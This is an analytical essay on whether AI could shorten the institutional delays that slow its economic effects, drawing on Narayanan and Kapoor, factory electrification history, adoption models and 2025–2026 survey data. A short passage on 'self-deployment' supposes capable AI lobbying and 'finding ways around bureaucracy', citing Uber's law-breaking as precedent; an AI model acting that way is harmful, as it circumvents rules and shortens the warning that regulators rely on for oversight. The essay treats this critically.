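# Could AI speed up the institutional change that is expected to slow its effects?

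## Why institutions are expected to slow the effects of AI

A new technology usually changes an economy long after it first works, because companies have to learn what it is good for, staff have to change how they work, and laws and equipment that suited the old methods have to be replaced. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology through the people and organizations that could use it. *Absorption* is the set of changes in habits, organizations, law and equipment that let a society make full use of the technology. When a firm buys every employee an AI subscription but keeps all its procedures the same, diffusion has occurred with almost no absorption.

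Many people who study artificial intelligence expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on absorption than on what AI systems can do. This claim is called the *absorption bottleneck*. Others reply that AI, unlike electricity or the computer, can do some of the work of getting itself adopted. A capable enough system could sell AI, fit it into a company's software, train the staff, lobby legislators and apply for permits. If this *self-deployment* works on a large scale, the delay institutions impose could shrink as AI improves.

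People often confuse how quickly AI improves with how quickly society changes. AI systems could improve enormously in a year while hospitals, courts and insurers carried on much as before. Society could also change quickly while AI hardly improved, if companies caught up with what existing systems can do. *Slow takeoff* here means that AI's effects grow over years or decades, so that society can respond along the way, and it is compatible with very fast technical progress.

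The speed at which institutions absorb AI matters for oversight, the ability of regulators, courts, boards and the public to notice what AI is doing, judge it, and change or stop it. When absorption is slow, overseers get a warning, because the first few hospitals to use a system badly come to light before most hospitals have bought it. Much policy advice relies on that interval, often implicitly. If AI shortens the interval but regulators still take as long to investigate a problem and write a rule, they may not act until after the large effects have arrived.

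### Four stages between an invention and its effects

The best-known case for slow effects is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, both of which transformed the world. They call AI "normal" because they think it will probably reach society the way earlier technologies did, not because they think its effects will be small. They expect its transformative economic and social effects to take decades, but they present this as the median outcome rather than a certainty.

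*AI as Normal Technology* adapts an older theory of how innovations spread and divides the process into four stages. Invention produces better methods and more capable models. Product development turns a model into something people can depend on. Adoption starts when individuals find uses for the product, learn where it goes wrong and work around the faults. In adaptation, whole organizations and industries have to change, and sometimes laws do too. In a conversation with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan called this the most time-consuming step. His slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each stage, a way to measure it and some limits on its speed.

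| Stage | Example | Measure | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models, the systems behind chatbots | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same ideas |
| Product development | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | The gap between doing a task once and doing it reliably |
| Adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
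| Adaptation | Software made to order for each user | Economic indicators | Changes to organizations, laws and norms |

People in this area often talk past each other because they rely on different measures in the table. A benchmark score is evidence about invention, but not about anything further down the table. As Narayanan points out in the slides, AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering bar exam questions.

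Narayanan's example of adaptation, the last stage, is a change in how software companies work. Suppose AI could write a large company's software from a prompt. It would then make little sense for a software firm to build one product and force thousands of clients to adapt their work to it. Developers would instead meet with each client, find out what a particular team needs and generate the software on the spot. That would change what a software company is, what its customers pay for and who does the work. Narayanan told O'Reilly that he expects this to take decades, and that the rate at which AI improves has little to do with it.

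*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) concludes that instant access to AI has probably made its diffusion slightly faster. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a developer can put a new ability in front of hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready, but dispute that AI therefore spreads far faster than electricity did. People who wanted the internet in the 1990s had to wait for computer prices to fall, and meanwhile picked up some experience at work or at a friend's house. With AI there is no such wait, so people constantly have to decide whether to use it, and adoption feels like a tsunami. But access is only one step in adoption, and almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor also say their forecast never depended on AI progress stalling, so neither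 the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 nor a breakthrough tomorrow should change anyone's mind about it.

Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim in the guide is that many limits on the power of AI systems "are (and should be) external to those systems", so AI cannot overcome them by improving its own technical design. They give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everybody can see the drawbacks of not modernizing. They also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that earlier technology had already made quick, while the slow parts stay slow because of regulation or other outside constraints.

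The words in brackets make this claim a recommendation as well as a forecast, and people could give up a limit that they *should* keep. An AI system's work can also affect limits that lie outside the system. Redesigning a model doesn't change a hospital's purchasing rules, but a model that drafts the hospital's tender, answers the security questionnaire and prepares the board paper might considerably reduce the delay those rules cause. The argument from external limits doesn't cover this second possibility, which is the one that matters for self-deployment.

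Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence has also shifted a little on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Narayanan told O'Reilly in 2025 that he and Kapoor did not expect it to be an exception to the historical pattern, though they concede in a footnote to the guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement arrives. A year later, in the conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, and gave self-improvement as the example. He still held that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

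### What happened when factories electrified

The four stages draw on economic history described in "The Dynamo and the Computer" (a dynamo is an electric generator). The economist Paul David set out in this 1990 article to explain why the spread of computers in the 1980s had not shown up in the productivity statistics. He argued that electricity had followed the same pattern. Edison's first central power stations opened in London and New York in 1882. By the turn of the century, only 3% of homes had electric light and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery, according to David's figures, which Pethokoukis (2023) repeats in *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*.

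The share then rose to 25% in 1909, just over half in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929 (Devine 1983, *From Shafts to Wires*). Productivity took even longer to respond. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright 1999) describes a pause of about three decades in which American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year relative to the capital and labour used. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year by the same measure, with gains in nearly every branch of industry.

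The gap arose from how steam-powered factories worked. One engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work called for a different layout. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were busy, and a single breakdown could stop the whole plant.

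Manufacturers first used electricity to replace the steam engine and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, one electric motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. Manufacturers then adopted "group drive", in which separate motors turned shorter shafts for separate groups of machines. Devine puts the typical saving in coal at 20 to 25%, but fuel made up only 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of the total.

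The large gains came with "unit drive", a motor on every machine. The owner no longer needed shafts, so the machines could be arranged in the order of the work. Cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been. Roofs no longer had to carry heavy machinery, so buildings could be lighter and have a single storey. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarized manufacturers' reports that electric driving often raised output by 20 or 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers.

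So well-informed people knew about the benefits at least two decades before most factories gained them. By 1904, in Devine's account, most observers expected unit drive to take over for nearly all large tools, yet group drive still had vigorous defenders in 1926, and one shoe factory in Maine ran its old shafts from electric motors until 1962. David thought the delay was largely because it did not pay to scrap serviceable plants designed for steam or water. He also pointed to a shortage of know-how, since architects and engineers had to learn the new approach by working out the details for many kinds of factory in many places.

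The history is more complicated than arguments about AI suggest. David and Wright warn against explaining the 1920s by technology alone. State-regulated regional utilities cut the real price of electricity from about 1914 onwards. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher, relative to general prices, than a decade earlier. Higher wages gave employers a strong reason to reorganize. Investment was also booming, so owners were building new plants anyway.

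Whether AI could shorten its own delay depends partly on which of these causes more expertise would have removed. An unlimited supply of good factory architects in 1900 would have dealt with the shortage of know-how, but it would have done much less about the sunk cost of the old buildings and nothing about immigration law. Much office work today runs on computers that companies already own, so less physical rebuilding may be needed this time, although procedures, contracts and job descriptions can also be sunk investments.

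### The argument that capable AI would deploy itself

People who expect self-deployment accept that much the same obstacles will matter for the foreseeable future. AI may need real-world experience before it can do a job well, businesses have to work out how to fit it into their workflows, managers are slow to trust it, and regulation and bureaucracy delay its use. The self-deployment claim is about a later kind of AI, which by definition is at least as good as the best human scientists, consultants and salespeople.

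The key premise is that expert labour already wears such obstacles down. A good consultant can get a new system working inside a reluctant company, a good lobbyist can get a rule changed, and a good scientist can pick out the few experiments worth running. There just aren't many of these people. AI that matched them would end the shortage, and whoever controlled it could direct the new supply at each obstacle in turn:

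- **Experience.** The AI would learn a job as a new employee does, by shadowing colleagues and asking about their work, so nobody would have to build it a special training environment. What one copy learned, all the others could use.
- **Integration.** AI companies could offer free AI consultants to draw up a plan for each customer, followed by a month's free trial of an AI workforce.
- **Trust.** AI salespeople could address a manager's particular worries. For managers who wanted to deal with a person, the company could send a human salesperson with AI assistance. Once competitors signed up, holding out would become expensive.
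- **Regulation.** The same skills would go into lobbying and into finding ways around bureaucracy. The precedent is Uber, the ride-hailing company, which broke laws in order to grow quickly and by doing so acquired customers whom politicians did not want to upset.

All of this could happen with AI still under human control. A large AI company could plan it centrally, or it could result from thousands of separate decisions by firms that want an edge over their rivals.

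Supporters of the argument concede that people can use labour to add obstacles as well as to remove them. For example, a non-profit can show that a company is breaking the rules, and legislators can forbid experiments that an AI system would have learned from. A society that continued to distrust AI could keep adoption slow in this way. Supporters expect such resistance to grow as AI matters more, but to fail because AI companies get to use their technology first and everybody else has to catch up.

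That last step seems doubtful. A head start matters a great deal if companies keep their best systems to themselves, but much less if they also sell them to the non-profits, regulators and competitors who want to slow them down. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in legal services, where competition is intense, productivity gains already feed an arms race that does little for society. If AI lets both sides in a case do more legal work, the case may well take longer to settle. The argument also assumes a lot in how it defines the AI. Such a system would be a superb consultant, but it is an open question whether a lack of superb consultants is why air traffic control has changed so little since the 1950s.

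*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls views of this kind "technological determinism", the belief that superintelligence will transform society by "obliterating downstream bottlenecks". The paper, which announced a new research organization to study such bottlenecks, attributes this belief to many heads of AI companies. The label doesn't quite fit self-deployment, which at least offers a mechanism, a sudden abundance of skilled labour, that one can check against each obstacle.

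### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

One of those company heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, has been more cautious when pressed. In a February 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel told him that "diffusion is cope", a comforting excuse for what models cannot do. Patel asked Amodei to compare AI with a new employee. An AI system can read a company's messages and files in minutes, and copies of it can share what they know. An employer who hires a person risks choosing badly, but can take on any number of copies of a model that has already proved itself. Companies still hire people all the time, and pay more than $50 trillion a year in wages, because people are useful. Patel reasoned that if AI could do the same work, companies would find it easier to take on than people, so slow diffusion can't explain why they haven't.

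Patel was sceptical about present systems. He still hires people for simple text tasks, such as picking the best clips from a transcript, because a model does the job at about seven out of ten and doesn't get better at it as an employee would. But his premise supports the case for self-deployment, because if ability is what models lack, adoption should be quick once they gain it.

Amodei answered that slow diffusion is real and that the models' limits are not its only cause. He gave the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, which an individual developer can set up very easily. He said large companies have been adopting it faster than they usually adopt anything, but still many months later than start-ups. The tool has to pass legal, security and compliance reviews, and somebody has to set it up for every developer. Leaders have to be convinced that spending, say, $50 million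 makes sense, and then explain to managers two levels down how 3,000 developers will start using it. Some customers like the product enough to shortcut their usual purchasing process, which is a small piece of evidence that a better product can shorten the delay.

This is a good reply to Patel because a start-up and a bank that buy Claude Code get the same model, so the bank itself must be the reason it takes months longer to adopt it. Patel's comparison also leaves out that hiring people is easier in one way, because companies already have contracts, insurance and managers for human employees but have to invent the equivalents for AI.

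Amodei expects AI capabilities to rise along a steep curve and their spread through the economy to follow on another, somewhat behind, which he called "fast, but not infinitely fast". He described the whole process as a "soft takeoff". Even after AI reaches the level of what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, he thought trillions of dollars in revenue might take one or two years to arrive, or perhaps as many as five. As the head of an AI company, he has an obvious interest in predicting rapid adoption. But he also has to order computing capacity a year or two ahead, and he said that misjudging the growth of demand by a single year could bankrupt Anthropic. His caution is more credible than most forecasts because he gives something up by being cautious.

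Part of the gap between Amodei's one to five years and Narayanan and Kapoor's decades comes from measuring different things. Amodei counts sales, which track diffusion. A bank can buy an AI tool in the spring and take ten years to change its departments, its contracts and the rules it answers to, much as a mill owner could put an electric motor in the basement and leave 1,200 looms where they stood. Rapid sales therefore do little to refute a forecast about absorption, the time institutions take to reorganize around a technology. The factory history, however, comes from a time when the new technology could not help anyone redesign the building.

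## Which steps of adoption AI can shorten, and which set the pace

How much time AI could save by helping with its own adoption depends on what the delay consists of. A company that wants to rely on an AI system first has to decide to buy it. Its lawyers and security staff then review the system, its engineers connect it to the company's software and data, and its managers reorganize the work and train people. In medicine, finance and other regulated fields, an outside body may also have to approve the result. If each step begins when the one before it ends, the total time is

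T = L₁/a₁ + L₂/a₂ + L₃/a₃ + L₄/a₄ + L₅/a₅

where L is the length of a step without AI's help and a is the factor by which AI speeds it up. The table applies this to an imaginary company, and all its numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Months without AI's help | AI speeds the first four steps tenfold | AI speeds only deciding and integration tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
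| Legal and security review | 6 | 0.6 | 6 |
| Technical integration | 9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Reorganization and training | 9 | 0.9 | 9 |
| Outside approval | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 36 | 9 | 22.5 |

Speeding up four of the five steps tenfold makes the whole process only four times faster, because outside approval still takes six months. If AI speeds up only deciding and integration, roughly the work of a good salesperson and a good programmer, the company saves just over a third of the time. Even if the other four steps took no time, the six months of approval would limit the speed-up to sixfold. Speeding up those four steps a hundredfold instead of tenfold would save less than three more months. Once AI is good at one step, extending it to another therefore matters much more than improving it further at the first.

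Real adoption is more complicated than adding up the time each step takes. Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026), in *The Enterprise AI Playbook*, studied 51 AI deployments that were already producing measurable value, and 61% of them came after at least one failed attempt. A company that fails and starts again goes through some steps twice. Steps can also overlap. If the imaginary company could apply for approval on the first day, it would wait six months instead of nine with the tenfold speed-up.

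The deployments also give some idea of which steps are slow. Similar projects took weeks at one company and years at another, and Pereira and her co-authors attribute the difference to executive sponsorship, existing processes and users' willingness. Of the hardest problems people described, 77% concerned change management, data quality or process redesign. Legal, human resources, risk and compliance departments were the most common source of resistance (35%), ahead of the employees who would use the system (23%).

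One of the companies, a logistics firm with refrigerated trailers, received over 100,000 repair invoices a year, some by fax or telephone, and employed seven people full time to process them. Before AI could take over, the firm had to clean up 750 invoice templates, most of which were repetitive. Its experts checked thousands of the system's outputs on top of their normal work and explained every mistake. The president asked about progress and bottlenecks every week, which got the operations team to take part. A capable AI agent could surely have found the duplicate templates, and it might have needed fewer corrections. But the weekly questions worked because they came from the president, so it's harder to see how an agent could have taken over that role.

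These projects all succeeded, and the information came mainly from the people who ran them, so the sample can't show which steps cause projects to fail. Security review does seem to delay projects more often than it stops them. In EMA's *The State of AI Friction*, an analyst firm's survey of 152 IT and security leaders in April 2026, 82.9% reported that security or compliance reviews had delayed AI projects, mostly by a month or more. Pereira and her co-authors found no case in which security ended a project.

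Some of this delay is useful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, so the many steps between development and deployment give institutions chances to shape the outcome. Slow adoption also gives overseers warning, and a faster legal review shortens that warning even if the review is careful.

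### From one company to a whole economy

Organizations don't all start at the same time. The share that has adopted a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then steep, then slow again as only the reluctant are left. The standard description is the logistic curve,

F(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

where F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, t₀ is the moment when half of them have, and r sets the steepness. On this curve the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows by the same factor every year. Going from 10% to 90% means raising that ratio from 1/9 to 9, which is a factor of 81, and so takes ln(81)/r, or 4.39/r, years. At r = 0.4 that is 11 years, and at r = 1.2 it is 3.7 years.

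An r of 1.2 would be extraordinarily high. In *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic curves to the national histories of 112 technologies. The median r was 0.16 (27.5 years). It was 0.26 for digital technologies (about 17 years) and 0.08 for infrastructure (about 55 years). Newer technologies spread faster, and the most recent one in the data, which reached the market in 2011, had a median r of 0.61 (7.2 years). But they discarded every fit above 1.0 as possibly implausible, so their data can't rule out that some technology has spread at 1.2.

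Two of their comparisons bear on self-deployment. Technologies that need customizing for each user had a median r of 0.11, against 0.19 for standardized ones, which means they took roughly 17 years longer to go from 10% to 90%. If AI agents did the customizing, a system built around one company's procedures might spread more like a standard product. Cheap, light and short-lived technologies also generally spread faster, but that pattern disappeared among technologies adopted mainly by firms, so software's lack of physical bulk may speed its adoption by companies less than one would expect. All the characteristics together explained less than a third of the variation in speed, too little to support a precise forecast.

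Only rough values exist for AI. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits a logistic curve to nine years of McKinsey surveys of company AI use and obtains a steepness of 0.25, or about 18 years, but the data follow the curve poorly. For AI agents, the paper assumes a steepness of 0.85, or about five years. Steepness also leaves out the wait before a technology arrives. That adoption lag averages 41 years in *How do new technologies diffuse*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper covering 31 technologies in 139 countries.

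### Where persuasion would enter

The logistic curve describes how fast adoption goes without explaining why. The Bass model, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass proposed in 1969, separates two causes:

dF/dt = (1 − F)(p + qF)

The share that has not yet adopted, 1 − F, does so at the rate p + qF. The constant p represents influence that doesn't depend on how many others have adopted, such as advertising or a sales visit. The term qF represents imitation, which increases with the number of adopters. When p is zero, the equation reduces to the logistic curve with r = q. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, a survey by Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), gives the time when new adoptions peak as (ln q − ln p)/(p + q). The next table uses this formula and the model's solution for F, with illustrative starting values.

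| | Years until new adoptions peak | Years until 90% have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.01, q = 0.4 | 9.0 | 14.4 |
| Outside influence doubled (p = 0.02) | 7.1 | 12.5 |
| Imitation doubled (q = 0.8) | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Both doubled | 4.5 | 7.2 |

AI that writes better sales pitches, or delivers far more of them, mostly raises p. With these values, doubling p brings the 90% mark forward by about two years, while doubling q brings it forward by more than six. Persuaders would therefore gain most by strengthening imitation (q), but that is harder to do with words. A cautious hospital waits to see results at other hospitals, and AI can't report the first hospital's second-year results until that year is over. Shortening the steps inside each organization would help, because early adopters would have results to show sooner. Later versions of the model multiply the whole rate by a factor for price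 and similar influences, and the last row of the table uses a factor of two.

Companies may not copy each other as much as the model implies. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) cites research by Dahlke and colleagues that applied an epidemic-style model to AI and other digital technologies in over 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. But adoption can also follow an S-shaped curve when companies ignore each other and differ only in how ready they are to adopt. Fitting the model to that curve would give a high q even though there was no imitation for a persuader to amplify.

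Even a perfect persuader would shorten some steps much more than others. In the imaginary company, an instant decision would save only six of the 36 months. Persuasion could also win over a sceptical lawyer, a reluctant team or a legislator, but their steps involve other work besides being persuaded. The Bass model doesn't show this because it treats adoption as a single moment. It describes diffusion, after which each organization still has to absorb the technology.

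### Weak links in economic growth

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies a version of the same argument to the whole economy. It starts from William Baumol's observation that when one sector becomes much more productive, its prices fall, and a growing share of spending goes to the sectors that have not improved. A country that mechanizes its farms completely, for example, can end up spending most of its income on things other than food. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

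Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a production function in which output Y combines the outputs Yᵢ of many tasks:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. Infinite output of most tasks still leaves total output finite, and the scarcest task is a "weak link" that holds back the rest. From this the paper derives what happens if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of total costs, while everything else stays the same:

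gain in output = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of GDP, so with the paper's preferred σ of 0.3, infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. If AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive labour, which Jones and Tonetti take to be a third of GDP, output would rise by just under a fifth.

The step model is this formula with σ = 1/2 and shares of time instead of shares of cost. The first four steps take five-sixths of the imaginary company's 36 months, which gives the sixfold cap, 1/(1 − 5/6).

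Infinitely productive cognitive labour would raise output by half if σ is 0.5, and more than triple it if σ is 0.75. Jones and Tonetti support a low value partly with the history of computers. Chips hold 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American private business has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3%. That fits the view that more computing can't make up for shortages of other things. But those computers did a limited range of tasks. An AI agent that could move from bookkeeping to contract review might make up for shortages that spreadsheets never could, and past estimates of σ wouldn't reflect that.

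The formula also holds the set of automated tasks fixed, but in reality it grows. Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87% of the growth in American business productivity from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened if no further tasks had been automated after 1950. In their simulations, automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. In that case, income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

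The historical estimate has a weak foundation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks had been automated in each period, and they call relying on its answers "heroic". For the private sector, their lower bound on how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported.

People who expect faster change can accept that weak links exist. Bayesian Investor expects automation to happen earlier than Jones allows, and so predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040 in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces the gap between the two camps largely to how seriously they take these bottlenecks. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI will automate the remaining tasks, and a single striking ability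 is little evidence of that.

The tasks that are slowest to automate may not delay AI's risks as they delay its gains. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that large gains require automating nearly all the weak links, but that an attacker can do great damage by breaking one. Somebody who used AI to hack the financial system wouldn't need hospitals or courts to have adopted it first.

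### Construction, trials and waiting for results

Thinking and talking alone can't complete some steps of adoption. A manufacturer that needs a new factory building has to construct it. A carmaker has to drive its self-driving cars on real roads in real weather. A bank that uses AI to decide who gets five-year loans won't know for five years how well it chose. It can test the system on old loans, but those went only to applicants who met the bank's former rules.

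Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on Narayanan and Kapoor's work, illustrates the difference with two AI systems. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, surpassed every human player ever after three hours of training. Waymo's self-driving cars have been in development for about 20 years because each improvement depended on painstaking field trials. Self-play worked for chess because the rules are complete and a computer can play out a game almost instantly, neither of which is true of roads or hospitals. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in its maker's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases once hospitals used it.

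The usual reply is that a better reasoner would need fewer trials, because it would choose the most informative experiments, stop the hopeless ones early and learn more from each result. Suppose that developing a product takes five rounds of testing, each with two months of design and analysis and ten months of waiting, for a total of 60 months. Making the thinking ten times faster saves only nine months. If better reasoning also cuts the five rounds to two, the total falls to about 20 months. Removing whole rounds saves far more time than speeding up the thinking within them, but the step model leaves this out because speed is the only thing that changes in it.

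AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shape of a protein, is at least one good precedent. It made much laboratory work unnecessary. This worked because biologists had already spent decades measuring protein structures, which it could learn from, and because a given protein folds in much the same way every time. Organizations don't behave so consistently. If a new way of working raises sales by 2%, even a company with an excellent analyst needs many salespeople and several months to distinguish that from luck.

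Many trials are also run to convince someone else, such as a regulator or a cautious buyer. These people want to see that a system worked, and a prediction is a poor substitute until the predictor has a long record of being right, which also takes trials to build. Where experiments involve patients or whole communities, Narayanan and Kapoor expect societies to limit how many anyone may run, and think they should. So better reasoning could remove much of the exploratory testing, but the final confirming trial and its waiting time will probably remain.

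Research, like adoption, is limited by its slowest steps. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* applies the weak-links argument to the production of ideas and concludes that automating most research tasks has very different effects from automating all of them. For example, even if an AI read every paper and designed every experiment, a biology lab would still have to wait for its cells to grow.

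Physical limits matter far more for some uses than for others. The logistics company could test its invoice system on invoices it had already paid, and it had nothing physical to build. In office work like this, physical limits explain little of a years-long delay, and the rest comes from people and rules.

### Does every step have to happen?

The most questionable assumption is that every adopter must go through every step. In the step model, AI can make a step ten or a hundred times shorter but can never remove it, and Jones and Tonetti likewise assume a fixed set of tasks that are all essential. Yet a company founded last month has no old departments to reorganize, and one that sells in a lightly regulated country may need nobody's permission. Without reorganization and outside approval, the 36 months in the example fall to 21 even before AI speeds anything up. A tenfold speed-up then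 cuts the total to about two months, far less than the sixfold cap allowed. If customers moved to such companies, the economy could change before slower companies had finished adopting AI. A new bank, however, would still have to wait five years to find out whether its five-year loans were sound.

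## How fast people and organizations are taking up AI now

A claim that AI speeds up its own adoption needs a baseline. Surveys from late 2025 and 2026 put the share of organizations using AI between 18% and nearly 90%, partly because some researchers count companies and others count workers or payments. Few measure how much people use AI or what their employers gain from it.

### Individual users

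Individuals have taken up AI unusually quickly. *After the ChatGPT Moment*, published by the research group Epoch AI in mid-2025, compares ChatGPT with technologies that American households took up in the twentieth century. Electricity took about four decades to reach 70% of households, and the telephone took about six. Later technologies generally spread faster, so Epoch AI extended the trend to 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. The trend implied that a new technology would take about 8 years to reach 10% of Americans and 10.5 years to reach 30%. Counting only weekly users, ChatGPT reached 10% in just under two years and 30% about six months later.

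The comparison is a little unfair to the older technologies because ChatGPT was free to try. That may well explain much of the gap, though ChatGPT still spread quickly. Epoch AI also compared individuals with whole households, and it had to estimate the number of American users from website traffic.

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and over 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026). Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users by late October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026). Someone who opens an app once a month counts as a monthly user but usually not as a weekly one, so the gap between ChatGPT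 and Gemini may be larger than these totals suggest.

Most of these people probably use AI lightly. In April 2025 only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it, and Epoch AI thought that share had been falling. But paying customers switch to better models quickly. On OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models, nearly all the paid use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months. A customer switching models has already decided to buy and done most of the integration. A new ability may therefore reach existing customers within weeks, even if winning new customers takes years.

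### Companies

The most representative American figures come from the Census Bureau, which surveys 1.2 million businesses in rotation and asks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had used it rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a compilation of the results by the consultant Kent Applied. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the share averaged about 41% over the six latest surveys, according to *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* by the programmer Simon Willison (2026).

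The Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". It then asked about any business function, and the share jumped from about 10% to about 18%, as the economist Alex Tabarrok points out in *AI and Employment* (2026). In October 2026 an executive order led it to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", with the old name in brackets. The new wording seems to have made little difference, since the next two results were 24.2% and 25.0%.

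European statistical offices report rapid growth too. The share of EU businesses using AI rose from 7.7% in 2021 to 20.0% in 2025, according to data.europa.eu, the EU's open data portal. Among German companies with at least ten employees, the share rose from 26% in 2025 to 37% in 2026, according to Destatis' *Mehr als jedes dritte Unternehmen nutzt 2026 künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The Finnish share rose by 17 percentage points in a year, to 55%, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

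The logistic curve allows these speeds to be compared despite their different starting points. Its steepness, r, is the logarithm of the factor by which the ratio of adopters to non-adopters grows each year. In Germany the ratio rose from 26/74 to 37/63, a factor of 1.67, so r is ln(1.67), or 0.51.

| | Period | Share using AI | r | Years from 10% to 90% at this r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, narrow question | September 2023 to late 2025 | 3.7% to about 10% | about 0.5 | about 8 |
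| United States, broad question | November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% to 24.6% | 0.50 | 9 |
| European Union | 2021 to 2025 | 7.7% to 20.0% | 0.27 | 16 |
| Germany | 2025 to 2026 | 26% to 37% | 0.51 | 9 |
| Finland | 2025 to 2026 | 38% to 55% | 0.69 | 6 |

American and German companies are adopting AI about twice as fast as the median digital technology was adopted in the data of Greene, Gidden and colleagues (r = 0.26). The most recent technology they studied had a median r of 0.61, so the speed is high but not unprecedented. The EU average is lower partly because its data start in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

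The two American rows are the most relevant to self-deployment. AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, yet r stayed at about 0.5. If better AI made companies adopt it faster, r should have risen. This is only rough evidence, because the question changed between the two periods and the calculation assumes that every business will eventually adopt AI. If only 60% ever do, the values become 0.56 and 0.61, still nearly flat.

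### Why surveys of workers, companies and executives disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, by Jeffrey Allen (2026) of the Federal Reserve, compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. The table combines them with two other prominent figures. One comes from the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey, which Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026) describe in *The state of AI in 2026*. The other comes from the payment records of Ramp, a corporate card company, and appears in *AI adoption in 2026*, a comparison by the investor Nathan Benaich (2026).

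| Source of the data | What the figure counts | Date | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies (Census Bureau) | Companies that used AI in the last two weeks | December 2025 | 18% |
| Workers (Real-Time Population Survey) | Workers who use generative AI for work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | Workers whose employer uses AI | November 2025 | 78% |
| Payment records (Ramp) | Ramp's business customers that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
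| Employees and managers (McKinsey) | Respondents whose organization regularly uses AI in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

The first three figures could all be right. An economy might have 99 shops with one worker each and one company with 101 staff. If 40 people use AI, all of them at the company, then 1% of businesses use AI, 20% of workers use it, and just over half of all workers have an employer that uses it. The real economy is similarly lopsided. In the US, companies with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of all companies but employ 56% of workers, and they are the heaviest users of AI.

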